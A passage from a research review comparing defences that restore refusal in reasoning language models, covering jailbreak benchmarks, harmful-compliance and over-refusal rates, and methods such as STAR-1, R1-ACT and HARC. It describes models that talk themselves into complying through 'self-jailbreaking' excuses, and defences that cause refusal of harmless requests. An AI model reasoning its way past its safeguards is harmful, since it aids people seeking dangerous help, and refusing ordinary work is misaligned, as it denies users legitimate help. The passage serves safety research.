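Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled 7B and 8B models on 700 of the 40,000 examples in a WildJailbreak training set. They chose the examples with the largest refusal cliff, measured as

$$\mathrm{MS}=I-I',$$

where $I$ is the refusal score on the plateau and $I'$ is the final score after the drop. A trace that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, while one that stays at 0.2 throughout gets 0. The method therefore passes over unsafe traces in which the probe never detected much refusal.

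| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The percentages are harmful compliance rates. One pass through 700 examples in batches of four takes only 175 weight updates, so the models can hardly have learned what harm is from scratch. It is less clear whether selecting examples by the size of their cliff helped. No comparison set consisted of 700 random examples or the 700 with the smallest cliffs. If those worked equally well, the result would show only that a few examples are enough.

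Yin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They tested general ability on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. But a model can stay accurate on these benchmarks and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a Python process. The selection method could encourage over-refusal, because harmless requests have low refusal scores throughout and would rarely be among the 700 selected.

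Yong and Bach used even fewer safety examples. They started from the chat model behind s1.1-7B and repeated its training on the original 1,000 reasoning problems, adding 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of traces in which a model identifies the policy a request violates and then refuses. Harmful compliance on StrongReject was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for the original s1.1-7B. This prevented the damage rather than repairing it. The chat model already refused nearly all of these requests, and the 50 examples may have preserved that behaviour while the model learned to reason.

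About 37% of the retrained model's safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking, so the excuses no longer reliably led to compliance. Yong and Bach attribute this to the model becoming less compliant, and its projection onto their compliance direction did fall. They do not report what happened to perceived harmfulness. If excuses still lower it as much as before, the training changed compliance, and the model now refuses despite weaker recognition. If they no longer do, the training made recognition more robust.

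Some of the 37% may also be excuses that the model raised and then rejected. In the published example, the user asks how to create a boot sector virus. The model writes that it might discuss such viruses in a historical context, then writes that the user wants instructions, and refuses. An excuse like that may never have weakened the harmfulness signal.

The retraining worked less well on disguised requests, with 19.7% harmful compliance on WildJailbreak. For a Llama model the figure was 24.6%, and training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave a similar 21.4%. If the only fault were a weak link between recognition and refusal, twenty times as many examples should have strengthened it further. Yong and Bach suggest that the training needs to include disguised requests, which would make sense if the model often fails to recognise the harm in them.

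They do not report over-refusal either, and a less compliant model may refuse harmless requests too. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that STAR-1 training raised the distilled 7B model's over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%. Mixing fifty examples into reasoning training may cause a smaller increase, but harmful compliance alone is not enough to tell.

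### Counting refusals of harmless requests

Ri and colleagues measured the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal for nine defences on four models. Most defences reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal, and some increased both.

Three of the defences need no training. One of them, SafePath, starts the trace with "Let's think about safety first." In Phi-4-Reasoning, this lowered harmful compliance from 47.3% to 31.9% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 38.5% to 71.9%. The model then refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones (68.1%), so the reminder did not help it tell them apart. Another, PSR, pauses every 32 tokens of thinking to ask the model whether the text is harmful, and regenerates the passage if the answer is yes. In Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance stayed at 86.9%. This is some evidence against the idea that the model only needs a prompt to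 use what it recognises, though the regenerated passages may have been as harmful as the originals.

The other six defences retrain the model, and their results on Qwen3-8B show two ways to reduce harmful compliance. Retraining can lower the threshold for refusing, which increases refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, or it can make the model better at separating them. A rough calculation can distinguish these effects. It assumes that the model refuses whenever a single score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. Before training, Qwen3-8B refused 13.1% of the harmful requests and 6.0% of the harmless ones, so the two averages are 0.43 standard deviations apart. The last column shows the result of keeping that gap fixed and lowering the threshold until over-refusal reaches the measured rate.

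| Defence | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance expected from a lower threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 86.9% | – |
| STAR-1 | 45.5% | 41.0% | 37% |
| SafeKey | 28.0% | 56.3% | 56% |
| R1-ACT | 37.8% | 57.0% | 45% |
| ThinkSafe | 44.6% | 30.9% | 38% |
| RAPO | 35.0% | 34.7% | 48% |
| STAIR | 45.3% | 53.8% | 38% |

ThinkSafe trains a model on refusals and helpful answers that the model generated itself. It produced the largest fall in harmful compliance, but a lower threshold would account for most of that fall. Only RAPO, which rewards more thorough safety reasoning for riskier requests, did much better than the calculation predicts. It also did so in Olmo-3-7B-Think, where harmful compliance was 17.7% instead of the expected 40%. However, RAPO raised both rates in Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

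These results do not contradict those of Yin and colleagues, because the prompts were deliberately hard and the same defences might do better on plainly harmful requests such as those in JailbreakBench. But they show that a repair that works on obvious cases may not help the model distinguish difficult ones.

### Over-refusal without a recognition failure

If unsafe answers are action failures, one of the six defences, R1-ACT, should have avoided the trade-off, because it was designed to make models use their existing knowledge of harm. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested for this knowledge by asking two chat models and the distilled 7B and 8B reasoning models to classify 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The reasoning models did about as well as the chat models. Unlike the safety labels that Yong and Bach collected, this test would have penalised a model for calling everything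 harmful.

In and colleagues then told the distilled 7B model to decide whether each request was harmful before responding. The instruction reduced its average compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%.

R1-ACT trains the model to do this without the instruction: it restates the problem, assesses its harmfulness and only then works on a solution. The training traces for harmful requests stop after the assessment. The R1-ACT paper (In et al.) reports less over-refusal than with earlier methods. But when Ri and colleagues tested R1-ACT on four models, over-refusal rose in all of them and harmful compliance rose in three, including from 26.5% to 54.6% in GPT-OSS-20B.

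This does not refute the claim that the models already had the knowledge, because the training may have failed to activate it. Ri and colleagues kept the original training settings for models from other families. GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to reason about safety policies, and R1-ACT's short assessments may have replaced that reasoning. The training data could explain the over-refusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) counts 859 harmful and 100 harmless examples, so a model could label almost 90% of them correctly by calling every request harmful.

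Over-refusal after a repair also has a more general explanation. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models also learn to refuse in response to the harmless wording in harmful training requests. If many of those requests asked for a tutorial, for instance, the model might start refusing tutorials on baking bread. This could happen even in a model that recognised harm perfectly, so over-refusal does not prove that recognition was missing.

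### Tying refusal to the harmfulness signal

Chua and colleagues largely avoided the trade-off in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests project strongly onto both the harmfulness and refusal directions, while harmless requests project strongly onto neither. It also trains the model on written refusals and penalises changes to its answers to harmless requests.

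The researchers tested the models on harmful requests rewritten with four jailbreak methods. A judge rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to a harm score from 0 to 1, which is not the share of harmful answers. The score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen.

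Chua and colleagues also added the parts of the training one at a time. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the harm score averaged over three of the jailbreak methods:

| Training | Harm score | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% |
| Written refusals only | 0.180 | 23.9% |
| With a penalty for changing harmless answers | 0.233 | 6.5% |
| With both directions as well (full HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5% |

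Training on refusals alone produced the familiar trade-off between safety and over-refusal. The penalty removed the extra over-refusal without using the harmfulness direction, so the trade-off depends partly on the training method and is a poor measure of what the model recognises. Adding the two directions then roughly halved the harm score and reduced over-refusal further, as we would expect if the model had a useful harmfulness signal that was not guiding its refusals.

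HARC does more than connect the two signals, though. For a harmful request, the part of the loss that concerns the prompt is

$$L_h=\max(0,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where each $p$ is the cosine similarity between a hidden state and one of the directions, and $m$ is 0.5. The first term pushes the model to represent the request as more harmful, whatever happens to refusal. HARC may therefore have improved recognition too, and its success cannot be credited to a better link alone.

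The differences between jailbreaks are more informative. HARC helped least with requests disguised as code, which had produced little harmfulness signal in the earlier measurements. On these, Llama-3.1-8B's harm score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. On reworded requests, whose harm the model detected while answering, it fell from 0.470 to 0.060. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC amplifies existing recognition and does not create it. The result for the larger Llama-3.1-70B complicates this conclusion, because its score on code-disguised requests fell from 0.688 to 0.242. The larger model may have had more signal to amplify, but Chua and colleagues did not report how strong its signal was for these requests.

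HARC is also a substantial repair that took 4,000 updates with 24 examples each. Over-refusal did not always stay low in larger models; in Qwen-2.5-72B, for example, it rose from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot, another set of harmless requests.

### How much a cheap repair can distinguish

A repair that needs very little data is evidence against one kind of recognition failure, in which the model never learned what is harmful. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer with only 30 training prompts. At each step they created 30 randomly altered copies of the model and adjusted its weights towards the copies that scored best. The score rewarded both helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. Thirty prompts cannot cover much of the variety of harmful requests, so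 the model probably already knew most of what it needed. Latif and colleagues leave open how widely the improvement generalises.

A few examples could also repair the failure that Yong and Bach describe, in which excuses weaken recognition partway through the trace. Shortly before the answer, a STAR-1 trace states which policy the request violates, and this may strengthen the harmfulness signal again. Successful repair with few examples therefore doesn't show whether recognition had persisted or weakened. Failed repair doesn't show this either, because badly chosen training data can cause over-refusal in a model that recognises harm.

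To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to measure the harmfulness signal before and after the repair. They could give both versions of the model the same traces, excuses included, and measure the hidden states at the same inserted tokens. If the signal were equally strong in both versions but only the repaired one refused, that would point to an action failure in the original. If the signal faded only in the original, that would point to a recognition failure. Researchers could also penalise any change in the harmfulness projection during training and test whether a few examples still restored refusal.
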